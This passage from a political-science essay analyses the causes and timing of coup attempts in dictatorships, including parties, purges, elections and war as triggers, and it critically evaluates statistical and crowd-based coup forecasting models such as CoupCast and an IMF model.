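Kim and Sudduth argue that parties and legislatures should prevent reshuffling coups but not regime-change coups. A politburo that meets every week lets the dictator's allies see what he is doing and agree on a response. This makes them more able to remove him, but he knows that and so gives them fewer reasons to try. Regular meetings should also prevent some of the mistaken coups in the example above. But colonels who want to abolish a monarchy can't do so through a seat in the king's parliament, and they may resent those who have one.

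The table shows their logit estimates for coup attempts in 3,540 country-years, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows come from the model that includes a support party.

| | Reshuffling attempts | Regime-change attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Support party | −0.81 (0.21) | −0.21 (0.20) |
| Legislature | −0.56 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.26) |
| Leader from the military | 1.71 (0.32) | −0.06 (0.18) |
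| Income per head (log) | −0.11 (0.13) | −0.34 (0.11) |

A support party cuts the yearly probability of a reshuffling attempt from .039 to .019. Income has the opposite pattern and is clearly associated only with regime-change attempts. That may be another reason why findings about wealth differ among studies that combine all coups.

The evidence that parties don't prevent regime-change coups is weaker than Kim and Sudduth suggest. They call an effect on these coups negligible if it is smaller than .034, but the average yearly probability of an attempt is only about .042, so a party that halved the risk would count as having no meaningful effect. Their estimate of −0.21 is compatible with anything from a 45 percent cut in the odds to a 20 percent rise. The two estimates for parties differ by about two standard errors, if we treat them as independent, so parties probably work better against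 reshuffles than against regime-change coups.

Support parties are associated with a larger reduction in reshuffling attempts when their executive committees can make policy independently of the leader. In samples matched on income, coup history and other traits, the estimate is −1.41 for these parties and −0.69 for support parties of any kind. A dictator whose party only approves his decisions may therefore lose some of its protection against his allies.

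Rød (2012), in *Institutions Under Authoritarianism and Coup Attempts*, also found fewer attempts in autocracies with legislatures, parties or elections, but no difference between the variants. He counted all attempts together, which could hide a difference that exists only for reshuffles. One of his exceptions, Samuel Doe's 1980 overthrow of Liberia's government, fits Kim and Sudduth's argument because Doe was a master sergeant who had gained nothing from that government's institutions.

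### Sharing power and purging

*Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera 2015) reports a much larger effect of legislatures than Kim and Sudduth do. In 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, the risk of a successful coup was almost seven times higher without an elected legislature than with one. When Kim and Sudduth combine both kinds of coup, a legislature lowers the odds of an attempt by only about 13 percent, and the estimate isn't significant.

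Some of the gap could arise because the studies measure different outcomes. Albrecht and colleagues found that elite officers' coups succeed far more often than combat officers' coups. If legislatures mostly prevent coups by insiders, they prevent the ones most likely to succeed, so their effect will look larger in a count of successful coups than in a count of all attempts. Consistent with this, Kim and Sudduth find that legislatures significantly reduce successful coups.

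A sevenfold difference is still hard to believe. Juntas often close the legislature when they take power, and new juntas are at high risk of another coup, so the lack of a legislature may partly be a sign of the coup trap. Bove and Rivera control for the number of past coups and find the same pattern when they use the legislature's status one, two or three years earlier. The earlier data rule out the simplest explanation, that the coup itself closes the legislature, but not the possibility that unstable countries go without one for a decade.

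They also find that the risk of a successful coup rises with the number of purges. They argue that people close to the dictator will plot against him if they think they could be purged next. However, their count of purges, drawn from reports in the *New York Times*, includes the jailing of opponents outside the regime. The effect of purges is also unclear after one year, though it is significant after two and three. The delay could mean that survivors need time to organise, or that a long crisis leads to both purges and coups.

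### What dictators do after surviving a coup

A failed coup gives a dictator a reason and a good opportunity to take more power. He learns who his enemies are. Allies who stayed out of the plot have seen that a rival faction might replace them, so they may accept a stronger ruler as protection.

Timoneda and colleagues tested whether personalism increases after failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. The average personalism score rises by 0.009 in a year without an attempt and by 0.06 when the dictator survives one. Their model predicts a rise from 0.366 to 0.497 in the two years after a failed coup, when most of the gain occurs. In Algeria, Boumédiène dissolved the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces, and his score rose from 0.427 to 0.59.

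Most of the change is in the security forces. In Colpus data, the security half of the score rises by 0.128 in the three years on either side of a failed coup, while the party half rises by a statistically insignificant 0.042. Part of the security increase is almost automatic, because dictators arrest the plotters and purges count towards the score. When purges are excluded from the score, the security half rises by 0.083. The estimated long-run effect on the full score is smaller, at 0.04 to 0.06, and only marginally significant.

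Failed assassinations and the start of civil wars had no strong effect of this kind, which suggests that the effect depends on a threat from inside the regime. To estimate what would have happened without a failed coup, Timoneda and colleagues compared 23 leaders who survived one with a weighted group of leaders who later fell to a successful coup. After a year, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher. But the leaders who later fell may already have been failing to gain control of their armies, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect.

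If failed coups strengthen dictators, they should make later attempts harder, whereas we would expect later attempts to become easier if officers mainly learned how to plot from them. Libya is consistent with the first prediction. Gaddafi survived further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993, although he needed help from East German advisers in 1980.

### Does personalism raise or lower the number of attempts?

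Researchers disagree about how coup risk differs in personalist dictatorships. Song found that personalising the security forces lowers the risk of a coup. Qi found more attempts under personalist regimes than under dominant-party ones. Among regime types, Bove and Rivera highlight only military regimes as having a higher risk of a successful coup.

Song and Qi could both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a ruler in an unstable country cuts his yearly risk of a coup attempt from 10 to 6 percent by taking personal control of the army, while the risk in a stable party regime is 2 percent. Personalism has lowered his risk, but that risk is still three times the party regime's, so a comparison of regime types would make personalism look more dangerous. Failed coups make the comparison harder to interpret, because they increase personalism in countries where coups are already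 common. Rulers may also face more risk while they are taking personal control than afterwards, as Stevens did when he provoked a coup before he had secured his position.

Personalism may also change what kind of attack a ruler faces. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues, 2022) uses about 45,000 observations of autocracies from 1946 to 2010. The main threat is a reshuffling coup when personalism is low and a regime-change coup at middle levels, while at high levels rivals turn increasingly to assassination.

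The shift from reshuffling to regime change may be partly a matter of definition. If the leader alone decides how leaders are chosen, removing him is likely to end the regime, even if the plotters meant only to replace him. The turn to assassination is more informative about disposition and ability, because a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, while an assassin may need only a few helpers. If the same kinds of insiders who once staged coups are now trying to kill the ruler, they are still disposed to remove him and have lost only the ability to organise a coup. Because some assassins come from outside the regime, a test of this would have to count only attempts by people who held posts in it.

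## Why do attempts happen when they do?

Personal rule, weak parties and a history of coups can keep a country at risk for decades, so they don't explain why Colonel Zbiri sent his tanks against Boumédiène in December 1967 and not a year earlier. Researchers usually explain the timing with a trigger, a short-term event that sets off an attempt in a country already at risk. Zbiri's trigger was presumably the removal of five council members four days before.

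### Structural causes and triggers

Belkin and Schofer compare structural causes to the cholesterol that raises the risk of a heart attack over many years, and triggers to the jogging or stressful event that brings one on. They offer three tests for telling the two apart. Structural causes tend to change more slowly than triggers, which can come and go, and they are more deeply embedded in the political system. Triggers also tend not to produce coups where structural causes are absent.

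They sorted 21 causes from earlier research this way, then looked for structural causes to combine into an index of coup risk. To be included, a cause needed a convincing theory behind it, a measure available for every country, and evidence linking it to more coups.

| Group | Causes |
|---|---|
| Triggers (7) | Officers' personal grievances; the military's grievances as an organisation; the military's popularity; its unity of opinion; economic crisis; political crisis; coups in neighbouring countries |
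| Both (5) | External threat; war or defeat; foreign powers able to block a coup; the army's security doctrine; officers' political culture and professionalism |
| Structural, left out (6) | Institutions too weak to channel participation; colonial legacy; wealth; dependence on few exports; officers' class background; army size |
| Structural, kept (3) | Strength of civil society; legitimacy of the regime; past coups |

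Belkin and Schofer admit that the line between structural causes and triggers can be unclear. A civil war can create lasting conditions that make coups possible, and it can also set off a particular coup. Some of their other classifications are debatable too. They class officers' grievances as triggers because these can change suddenly, but Spain's officers in 1931 faced slow promotion because there were far too many of them, and a grievance like that lasts for years. They class legitimacy as structural because it usually takes years to develop, though they accept that it can sometimes change quickly.

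*Armies in Politics* links background causes to disposition and triggers to ability, because it holds that background causes create motives and triggers determine plotters' opportunities. This conflicts with Belkin and Schofer's list, where a sudden grievance, which is a motive, is a standard trigger. The review also counts the effectiveness of coup-proofing as a trigger, although a presidential guard can last as long as the regime. It seems better to treat the distinction between background causes and triggers as independent of the one between disposition and ability. Low pay and an abrupt dismissal both affect disposition, one slowly and the other at once. A divided army limits plotters' ability for decades, while a guard that goes unpaid for a month weakens the ruler only briefly.

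### An index of structural risk

Belkin and Schofer measured civil society by the number of memberships a country's people and groups held in international non-governmental organisations. They would have preferred to count domestic groups, but nobody had done so for every country. They measured legitimacy with two ratings of how openly and stably political groups compete. The third component was whether a successful coup had taken place in the previous ten years. They put all three on a common scale, reversed the first two so that higher scores meant a greater risk of a coup, and added them up for 167 states between 1960 and 2000.

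Belkin and Schofer report that they estimated 11.7 percent of their data points from other years. All of these estimates are in the membership counts, where they make up about 47 percent of the values, so that part of the index is less precise than the overall figure suggests. Belkin and Schofer defend the estimates on the grounds that memberships don't fluctuate much.

The past-coup component is also hard to reconcile with the idea that structural causes change slowly. Based on a calculation from their summary statistics, one successful coup immediately adds about 2.4 points to a country's score, roughly the gap between the averages for North America and central Europe. Those points disappear ten years later.

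Even so, the index separates safe country-years from dangerous ones well. The table divides them into four equal groups by score.

| Risk score | Country-years | With at least one attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Second quarter | 1,365 | 42 | 3.1% |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 68 | 5.0% |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 174 | 12.7% |

Some of this success was guaranteed, because Belkin and Schofer built their index only from causes already known to be associated with coups. A country's first coup attempt is a fairer test, since the index's past-coup component can't help predict it. Used alone, the index identified 47 percent of first attempts, but only about 4 percent of its warnings were followed by one. Across all attempts, it identified 55 percent, and 13 percent of its warnings were followed by an attempt.

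The table also shows that even in the index's highest-risk quarter, 87 percent of country-years passed without an attempt. Burundi, one of the five countries with the highest average scores, had eight attempts in 39 years. Structural risk doesn't explain why they happened in those years, but the explanation could be chance rather than triggers. A country with a constant 13 percent chance of an attempt each year would still have attempts in some years and not others.

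To show that triggers determine when coups are attempted, researchers have to find that attempts cluster around them. Belkin and Schofer deliberately left triggers out of their model because nobody can measure officers' grievances across countries and because protest data sometimes give only the year. A protest recorded in the same year as a coup may have been a reaction to it. They did include a yearly count of unrest as a control variable, and each additional event was associated with about 9 percent higher odds of a coup, but some of those events may also have been reactions to coups.

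Their third test is also hard to apply. Suppose some event multiplies the odds of an attempt by four in every country. In the safest quarter the yearly risk would rise from 0.4 to 1.7 percent, and in the most dangerous quarter from 12.7 to about 37 percent. The event would seem to depend on structural risk, although it multiplied the odds equally everywhere. Hiroi and Omori (2013), in *Causes and Triggers of Coups d'état*, make the stronger claim that regimes that are neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic have a higher underlying risk and also react more strongly to triggers.

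### Elections in dictatorships

Elections are among the best triggers to study because rulers usually set the date in advance and everyone knows it. Rød found fewer coup attempts in autocracies with legislatures, parties or elections, and argued that a ruler who "wins" by a huge margin looks nearly invincible. By that logic, a bad result should make a coup more likely. According to *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig 2017), Tore Wig and Espen Geelmuyden Rød reported in 2016 that the risk of a coup rose substantially after autocratic elections in which the opposition showed strength. Their explanation is that a strong opposition vote makes a popular revolt look possible, so members of the elite remove the ruler before the public can.

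Knutsen and colleagues studied the breakdown of 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. Only 10 percent of years had an election for the top office, but 35 percent of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. So regimes broke down in about 18 percent of election years and less than 4 percent of other years.

They also asked how long the danger lasts. Their model gives each election two effects that fade at different speeds, one halving every year and the other every eight years. The first raises the risk of breakdown and the second lowers it. By a calculation from their baseline estimates, these are the odds compared with an otherwise similar regime that holds no elections:

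| Years since the election | Odds of breakdown, relative to no elections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 |

A ruler who holds an election every five years would face half of the five-year danger in the election year, but the average odds over the cycle would be only about 1.3 times the odds without elections. On these estimates, elections affect when a regime falls much more than whether it falls. The protective effect in later years is less certain. It disappears in some versions of the model, in which case elections would add to the total danger.

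Regime breakdown differs from a coup attempt because it leaves out failed coups and includes revolutions and negotiated exits. Sometimes the regime had collapsed before the vote, as in Argentina after the Falklands War. Rulers also choose whether to hold elections, and may hold them when they are already in trouble. Knutsen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the spread of elections from country to country, which no single ruler controls, and the short-term danger remained.

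Guatemala shows why a single case is hard to read. The military regime's chosen candidate, General Guevara, won the presidential election of March 1982. Accusations of fraud led to protests and violence, and on 23 March officers overthrew President Lucas García, saying they would "restore order". The security services had expected the weeks after the vote to be dangerous. But García's choice of Guevara may already have turned part of the army against him, in which case officers might have acted without the fraud or the protests. (The dataset Knutsen and colleagues use doesn't count this coup as a regime breakdown at all.)

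Monthly or daily data would allow a sharper test. If the risk in an election year is five times normal and all the extra risk falls in the three months after the vote, the risk in those months is about 17 times normal. Yearly data would not show this. Dates also show which event came first, as the weekly data of Gläßel and colleagues did for strikes and demonstrations.

### War

About one in four coup attempts takes place during a civil war, according to Bell and Sudduth, but many of those attempts might have happened anyway. If war made an attempt 80 percent more likely, for example, lowering the wartime risk to the peacetime level would prevent a little under half of the wartime attempts, or about 11 percent of all attempts.

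A civil war also does little to explain when an attempt happens, because many civil wars last for years. A defeat or a rebel advance is a more likely trigger. Sudduth's *Who punishes the leader* found that when a civil war is going badly, people outside the ruling coalition are more likely to attempt a coup if the leader is to blame, while attempts are more likely to come from inside the coalition if he isn't. One possible reason is that a guilty leader's allies share the guilt and expect to fall with him. The same kind of defeat could therefore lead different groups to attempt a coup in different countries.

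Wars between states seem to have the opposite effect. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that coup risk declines during prolonged conflict with another state. They argue that such conflict closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. Finer counted wartime as an opportunity for intervention, but both could be right, because generals with enough influence have less need of a coup. In his example, German generals got their way in 1917 by threatening to resign.

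### Grievance, coordination and the fear of waiting

Triggers can affect a plotter's decision in different ways. A sudden dismissal or insult lowers the threshold p*, the chance of success he requires. A contested election or a huge crowd can raise p, his chance of success, because officers learn that the ruler is weak and that their colleagues know it too.

The remaining way depends on the value of waiting, which the simple rule ignores. Let V be what it is worth to the plotter to keep the chance of acting later. He then acts now only if

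pB − (1 − p)C > V, which means p > (C + V) / (B + C).

Suppose the plotter with B = 1 and C = 3 expects an 80 percent chance of success next year. Acting then would be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so V = 0.2 and he needs a chance of at least 3.2/4 = 0.80 to act today. His chance today is 0.78, so he waits. Then he hears that he will be transferred to a distant province next week. V falls to zero, his threshold drops to 0.75, and he acts, although neither his anger nor his chance of success has increased.

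Zbiri may have been in this position in 1967, as more of his allies lost their posts. Soldiers who strike before a new rival force is ready to fight would be another example. Knutsen and colleagues include this motive in their account of elections, in which a ruler's own supporters may stage a coup to prevent a revolution or a coup by outsiders.

Success rates can distinguish a rise in p from a rise in grievance or fear of waiting. A higher p should bring more successes, while grievance and fear both lead plotters with worse odds to try. Telling grievance from fear requires exact dates, because an officer angered by a purge acts after it, while an officer afraid of losing his command has reason to act before. The lower success rate that Bell and Sudduth found for coup attempts during civil wars could therefore reflect either grievance or fear, since officers who expect the rebels to win have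 less to gain by waiting.

### Why most triggers pass without an attempt

Most elections, purges and lost battles in dictatorships don't lead to a coup. One reason is that officers have to move together, as in the two-colonel game. In the model of *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, if a regime has survived earlier attempts, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to hold back. The model also has other equilibria, so the same event could produce a coup in one country and nothing in another with equally angry officers.

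Rulers can prepare as well, particularly for an event with a known date. They may pay the troops before an election or move commanders they distrust out of the capital. If these measures work, the data will show a trigger without an attempt.

Even a powerful trigger will usually pass quietly, because attempts are rare to begin with. Suppose the chance of an attempt in a coup-prone country is 0.5 percent in an ordinary month and 3 percent in a month with a trigger, and there are two such months a year. The expected number of attempts per year is

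10 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.11.

Trigger months contribute 0.06 of this, or about 55 percent. More than half of coups therefore come just after a trigger, but 97 of every 100 triggers are not followed by a coup. The real figures for elections show the same pattern. More than a third of the breakdowns fell in election years, but about 82 percent of election years had no breakdown.

Explaining a single coup therefore differs from explaining a rate of coups. An account of a single coup needs the trigger, because structural risk was about the same the month before. But the trigger is easily overrated, since another might have set off the coup a few months later. An explanation of a rate has to cover the triggers that nobody acted on, and whether triggers add attempts or only bring them forward. In the example, if triggers add attempts, a country without them would have 0.06 attempts a year instead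 of 0.11. If triggers only bring attempts forward, removing them would change the dates but barely change the number.

Triggers are also more common in some countries than others. A state with weak courts and parties will have more disputed elections and government crises, so part of the apparent effect of triggers on the rate of coups is the effect of structural risk, which makes triggers more frequent.

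## How well can coup attempts be forecast?

Most triggers pass without a coup attempt, so forecasters can't be expected to predict the month in which a president will be overthrown. They usually rank countries by their estimated risk of an attempt in the coming year. Most attempts happen in countries near the top of these lists, but in any given year most of those countries have none.

### Why accuracy misleads

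A model can fit past coups closely by capturing details that will not recur. Forecasters guard against this with out-of-sample testing, in which they estimate the model on some years, such as 1960 to 2006, and score its predictions for later years.

Suppose 5 of 160 countries have a coup attempt in a year. A model flags 80 percent of those five and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 155.

| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
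|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 132 | 133 |
| Total | 5 | 155 | 160 |

Recall is the share of attempts that the model flags, here 4 of 5, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by an attempt, here 4 of 27, or about 15 percent. Accuracy is the share of all countries that the model classifies correctly, here 136 of 160, or 85 percent. A model that always predicted "no coup" would have a higher accuracy, 97 percent, but its recall would be zero.

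Precision is low mainly because attempts are rare. If b is the share of countries with an attempt, r the recall and f the share of quiet countries wrongly flagged, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If a model flags 80 percent of the countries that have a coup attempt and 15 percent of those that don't, and 5 of 160 countries have an attempt, its precision is about 15 percent, meaning that about 15 percent of the flagged countries have an attempt. If attempts become rarer and only 1.2 percent of countries have one, precision drops to about 6 percent, although the model distinguishes the two groups of countries as well as before.

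A warning that is right 15 percent of the time can still justify a precaution if the loss it would prevent is more than about seven times its cost. An embassy could reasonably update its evacuation plan on such a warning, but a bank would need stronger evidence before calling in all its loans.

A forecaster can raise recall by issuing warnings at a lower level of risk, but this produces more false alarms. Two common measures therefore summarize performance across all cut-offs. AUC-ROC is the probability that the model ranks a random country-year with an attempt above a random country-year without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives b, the share of country-years with an attempt, so a low value can still beat chance.

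### Ulfelder, Ward and Beger

The political scientist Jay Ulfelder published coup forecasts every year from 2012 to 2015. His inputs for 2014 included a country's former colonial ruler, GDP and record of coups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predicting the coups of 2014*. He averaged two models' forecasts and sorted countries into fifths by estimated risk. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014) quotes his estimate that the top fifth would contain nearly 80 percent of the countries with attempts.

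The top fifth had about 40 countries. If four countries had attempts that year, about three would be among those 40, which is a precision of 7 or 8 percent. Ulfelder warned that "the safest bet for any country almost any year" was no attempt. Mic's *This Map Shows Where The Next Military Coup Will Likely Happen* joked that Guinea was the place to avoid in 2014, but the coup there came in 2021.

Michael Ward of Duke University and his colleagues began by forecasting a wider range of events than coups. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast any unexpected change of leader that broke a state's laws or conventions, which includes revolutions but not failed coups. Their monthly data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and contained 45 such events, or about one for every 600 country-months.

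Some forecasters have combined several split-population duration models. An ordinary duration model estimates how long each country will go before an event, and assumes that every country will eventually have one. A split-population model allows for countries that are effectively immune. It estimates the chance that a country is at risk and, if it is, how soon an event would come. This resembles the distinction between structural risk and triggers, but the variables used to estimate timing still have to change quickly enough to be useful.

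Ward and Beger turned to coups alone for 2017. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) sets out the method. They used two techniques that can sift a large number of variables. Lasso regression drops the weak predictors, and a random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. They forecast successful and failed coups separately and then combined the two. Turkey had a 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one, so its chance of an attempt was

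1 − (0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 0.10.

In tests on 2007 to 2016, the combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.806 and an AUC-PR of 0.052. The later version in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* did about as well on 2010 to 2019, with 0.810 and 0.047. Only 1.2 percent of country-years in that test had an attempt, so the AUC-PR was about four times what random guessing would give. But with an average precision under 5 percent, the forecast still gave about twenty warnings for every attempt.

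The later test contained only 18 country-years with an attempt, so small differences between models mean little. The 2017 project also lost about 30 percent of the attempts since 1960, mostly for lack of economic statistics, and many of the missing country-years are from newly independent states of the 1960s and 1970s.

In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave Burundi the highest risk, 12 percent, and expected about five attempts worldwide that year. They thought five was probably too many, because the models were trained on decades with five to ten attempts a year, and there had been only two to four a year since 2001. Models with this problem can still rank countries well, even if they overstate the risk for all of them.

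The probabilities for safe countries are especially uncertain. Ward and Beger gave the United States a 2 percent annual chance of a coup attempt and ranked it 103rd out of 161 countries, which they attributed to its infant mortality. Three years earlier, Ulfelder had estimated 0.15 percent. The first estimate implies an attempt about every 50 years and the second about every 670, so researchers cannot realistically wait long enough to learn which is closer.

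### CoupCast

CoupCast, the most ambitious public forecasting system, estimated each national leader's risk of a coup every month. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of sudden regime change.

According to *Predicting Regime Change*, a summary of a *Washington Post* report, a team combined a random forest with a set of regressions. They fitted the first regression to data for 1950 to 1974 to predict 1975. Then they added the 1975 predictions to the data, refitted the model to predict 1976, and so on. The two methods did about equally well, and combining them worked much better. The team had about 600 coups to learn from.

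One Earth Future's *Version Notes* lists GDP, infant mortality, rainfall, regime type and election dates among the inputs. Rainfall and elections change from month to month, so in principle they can help predict when a coup attempt will happen. The team sometimes reclassified regimes for months already past, and in August 2020 it reported 156 corrections to its election list. A test on corrected data can overstate a model's accuracy, because a forecaster at the time would have had the uncorrected data.

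CoupCast's best-known successes were Chad and Mali in 2021. In Chad, President Idriss Déby died in battle against rebels, and the army then dissolved the government and installed his son. CoupCast's inputs could show that Chad was fragile, but they could hardly have shown that its president was about to be killed.

One Earth Future's director came to doubt that CoupCast's forecasts would affect policy, and the organisation gave the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Jonathan Powell now directs it at the University of Kentucky. His team planned a relaunch for spring 2025, but the latest estimates on the project's page are from August 2021.

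### The IMF model

In *Political Fragility* (2024), Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund built a model with 55 predictors and data on 192 countries. They believed they were the first to use machine learning to predict coups, but Ward and Beger had published random-forest forecasts seven years earlier.

They compared a random forest with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. To choose between them, they trained both on 1970 to 2009 and tested them on 2010 and 2011. They then repeatedly added two years to the training data and tested on the next two, up to 2019. This is stricter than testing on randomly chosen years, which can let a model train on data from 2015 and then predict 2005.

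The chosen model had an AUC-ROC of 0.878 for 2020 to 2022. Ten countries had coup attempts between 2020 and September 2023, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest scores. We would expect 25 countries picked at random to include one or two of the ten.

This is a good result, but weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because each country's place in the top 25 depends on its average score for 2020, 2021 and 2022. A past coup is one of the model's strongest warning signs, so the August 2020 coup in Mali would have raised the country's scores for the next two years. Using that coup to forecast 2021 is fair, but the list doesn't show which countries would have ranked in the top 25 at the end of 2019.

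Cebotari and colleagues withheld the names of the high-scoring countries that had no coup, because they thought the names were too sensitive to publish. Of the 25 warnings, nine were correct and 16 were not, a precision of 36 percent over almost four years. There were 15 attempts worldwide in that time, or about four a year, so even if all of them had been in the top 25, no more than about one in six warnings would have been right in a typical year.

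They also don't compare their model with a simple rule, such as flagging every country with a recent attempt. *Breaking point*, a September 2025 report by EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, lists eight African countries that had coup attempts in the wave after 2019, and all but Chad had also had an attempt between 2000 and 2019. The rule would have flagged most of the countries in the wave, but also many countries that had no attempt during it.

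Niger's score in the IMF model is high partly because of coups in neighbouring countries. Miller and colleagues found almost no evidence that coups spread, but nearby coups can still improve a forecast if they indicate that the region is in trouble.

### The LSE student project

Master's students at the London School of Economics tested two models using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. One estimates how much each variable adds to a country's coup risk, and the other finds the past cases most similar to that country. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten most similar cases had been followed by coups.

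The project and the IMF model both treat past coups as a warning sign. LSE reports that growth, inflation and poverty are relatively weak predictors on their own, whereas Cebotari and colleagues count low growth and high inflation among the main stressors. Two models can produce similar rankings while giving weight to different factors, because poverty, weak courts, young populations and past coups tend to occur in the same places.

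The students' models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The students explain that structural variables can't detect crises that come from political rhetoric and the erosion of norms. They used the Cline Center's list of coup attempts. If they had used Powell and Thyne's narrower list, the models would probably not have had to predict either event.

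The project also compares a country's risk with its own average. Haiti's predicted probability in 2024 was about 0.3, which the students considered low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's average. They write that a coup occurred weeks later. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6 percent of years would be at least that far above average, or about nine of 150 countries every year. The measure is a sensible way to try to predict timing, but one success among perhaps nine warnings a year is little evidence that it works. And since real attempts occur in only a few percent of country-years, 0.3 can't be a literal probability if it counts as low.

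### Crowd forecasts

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from volunteers, who can use the day's news as well as annual data such as GDP. Their questions usually cover a whole continent, where a coup attempt is much more likely than in any single country.

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025), 69 people forecast the chance of a successful coup within six months. The question closed on 12 October 2025 because of the coup in Madagascar, and the crowd's forecast at that point was 28 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Counting a successful coup as 1, the crowd's forecast scored (0.28 − 1)², or 0.52, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

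One result is little evidence of a forecast's accuracy, because events with a 28 percent chance should happen 28 percent of the time. But 28 percent was low by historical standards. The question's background section lists nine successful coups in Africa since 2020, or about 1.7 a year up to April 2025. If coups occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months would be about 58 percent. The forecasters may have given more weight to the quiet period after Gabon's coup in August 2023. In another round of the same question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's final forecast was 49 percent.

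A month after the Madagascar coup, 97 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) put the chance of one before the end of the year at 30 percent. The rate of coups since 2020 would imply about 19 percent for Africa in those six weeks, so the forecast was higher than the historical rate justified. Officers overthrew Guinea-Bissau's president later that month, but Metaculus had already annulled the question, so nobody received a score for it.

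### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

The coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, the failed attempt in Benin and the fighting in Niger in August 2026 would have been a good test of country forecasts, but few were available. The latest estimates on CoupCast's page were four years old when the Madagascar coup happened, Ward and Beger's forecast was from 2020, and the IMF's published scores ended in 2022.

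EIFO's report came out weeks before the first of the four attempts. Its section on coup attempts identifies an elevated risk in the Sahel, which is consistent with the attempt in Niger, and calls Guinea-Bissau the most coup-prone country since 1980. It also mentions parts of southern Africa, but doesn't single out Madagascar or Benin. EIFO says its model doesn't predict when a crisis will occur.

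Niger and Guinea-Bissau were easy cases because both had seen coup attempts within the previous five years. Madagascar and Benin were harder. Madagascar's last coup was in 2009 and Benin's last successful one was in 1972, so neither would have received any points from the past-coup part of Belkin and Schofer's index, which covers only the previous ten years.

Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État*, found that successful coups are most likely where the median age is 20.5 years or less. By UN estimates, this threshold would have identified all four countries, and fewer than a quarter of the world's states meet it. Cincotta uses the pattern to forecast where coups will cluster over two decades and considers it too uncertain for individual countries. Median age changes too slowly to explain why Benin's soldiers acted in December 2025 rather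 than at another time.

Two of the four events are also hard to score, because observers disagree about what happened:

- **Niger.** Soldiers seized part of an air base and attacked the presidential palace, until the presidential guard and Russian paramilitaries defeated them. The defence ministry called it a "spontaneous outburst". In RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt*, the researcher Yvan Guichaoua leans towards an attempted coup, because the soldiers attacked the palace, the airport and national television, the classic targets.
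- **Guinea-Bissau.** Opposition parties suspected that President Embaló had staged his own overthrow to avoid losing an election, which he denies. PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau* reports that the authorities have since begun removing his allies from the army and the government, which makes the suspicion less likely. If it were true, Powell and Thyne's rules might exclude the event as a self-coup.

With so few attempts in a year, reclassifying two of them could noticeably change a model's measured recall.

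### Ranking or timing?

A model can reach an AUC-ROC of about 0.8 without predicting when a coup attempt will happen. Suppose 40 of 160 countries always have a 10 percent yearly chance of an attempt, and the other 120 together average one attempt a year. A forecaster who knows which countries belong to which group, and issues the same list every year, would score about 0.78.

About five countries have attempts each year, and four of them are in the risky group. In a random pair of one country with an attempt and one without, the first is in the risky group and the second in the safe group about 61 percent of the time. About 34 percent of the time they are in the same group, so the forecaster has to guess and is right half the time. The forecaster's AUC-ROC is therefore about 0.61 + 0.17 = 0.78 without any information about timing, which is close to Ward and Beger's 0.81.

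Real models include some variables that change, so they may predict timing a little better than a fixed list would. Cebotari and colleagues say their model captures differences between countries more than short-term stresses. Its most important predictor for 1970 to 2019 was the share of older people in the population, which barely changes from one year to the next. A post on Predictive Heuristics explains that forecasters need predictors that change to predict something that changes, and that structural models are even worse at timing over periods shorter than a year.

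Turkey is the best-known case where a country's forecast risk rose before an attempt. When Ward and Beger ran their model as if it were the start of 2016, Turkey jumped to 26th place for risk of any coup attempt, from a lower rank the year before. But they ran it after the attempt that July. To know whether such jumps are useful, we'd also need to know how many other countries jumped and then had no attempt. A fairer test would compare each country's score in the year of an attempt with its own scores in other years.

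Ward and Beger left election dates out of their model, although including them is an obvious way to improve timing, partly because some elections result from coups. Ghana's 1966 coup led to an election in 1969, and another coup followed in 1972. If a model tested on historical data counted the months until the next election, it would use the 1969 election, which nobody could have known about in 1965. The test would therefore overstate how well the model could forecast future coups.

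### Does separating disposition from ability help?

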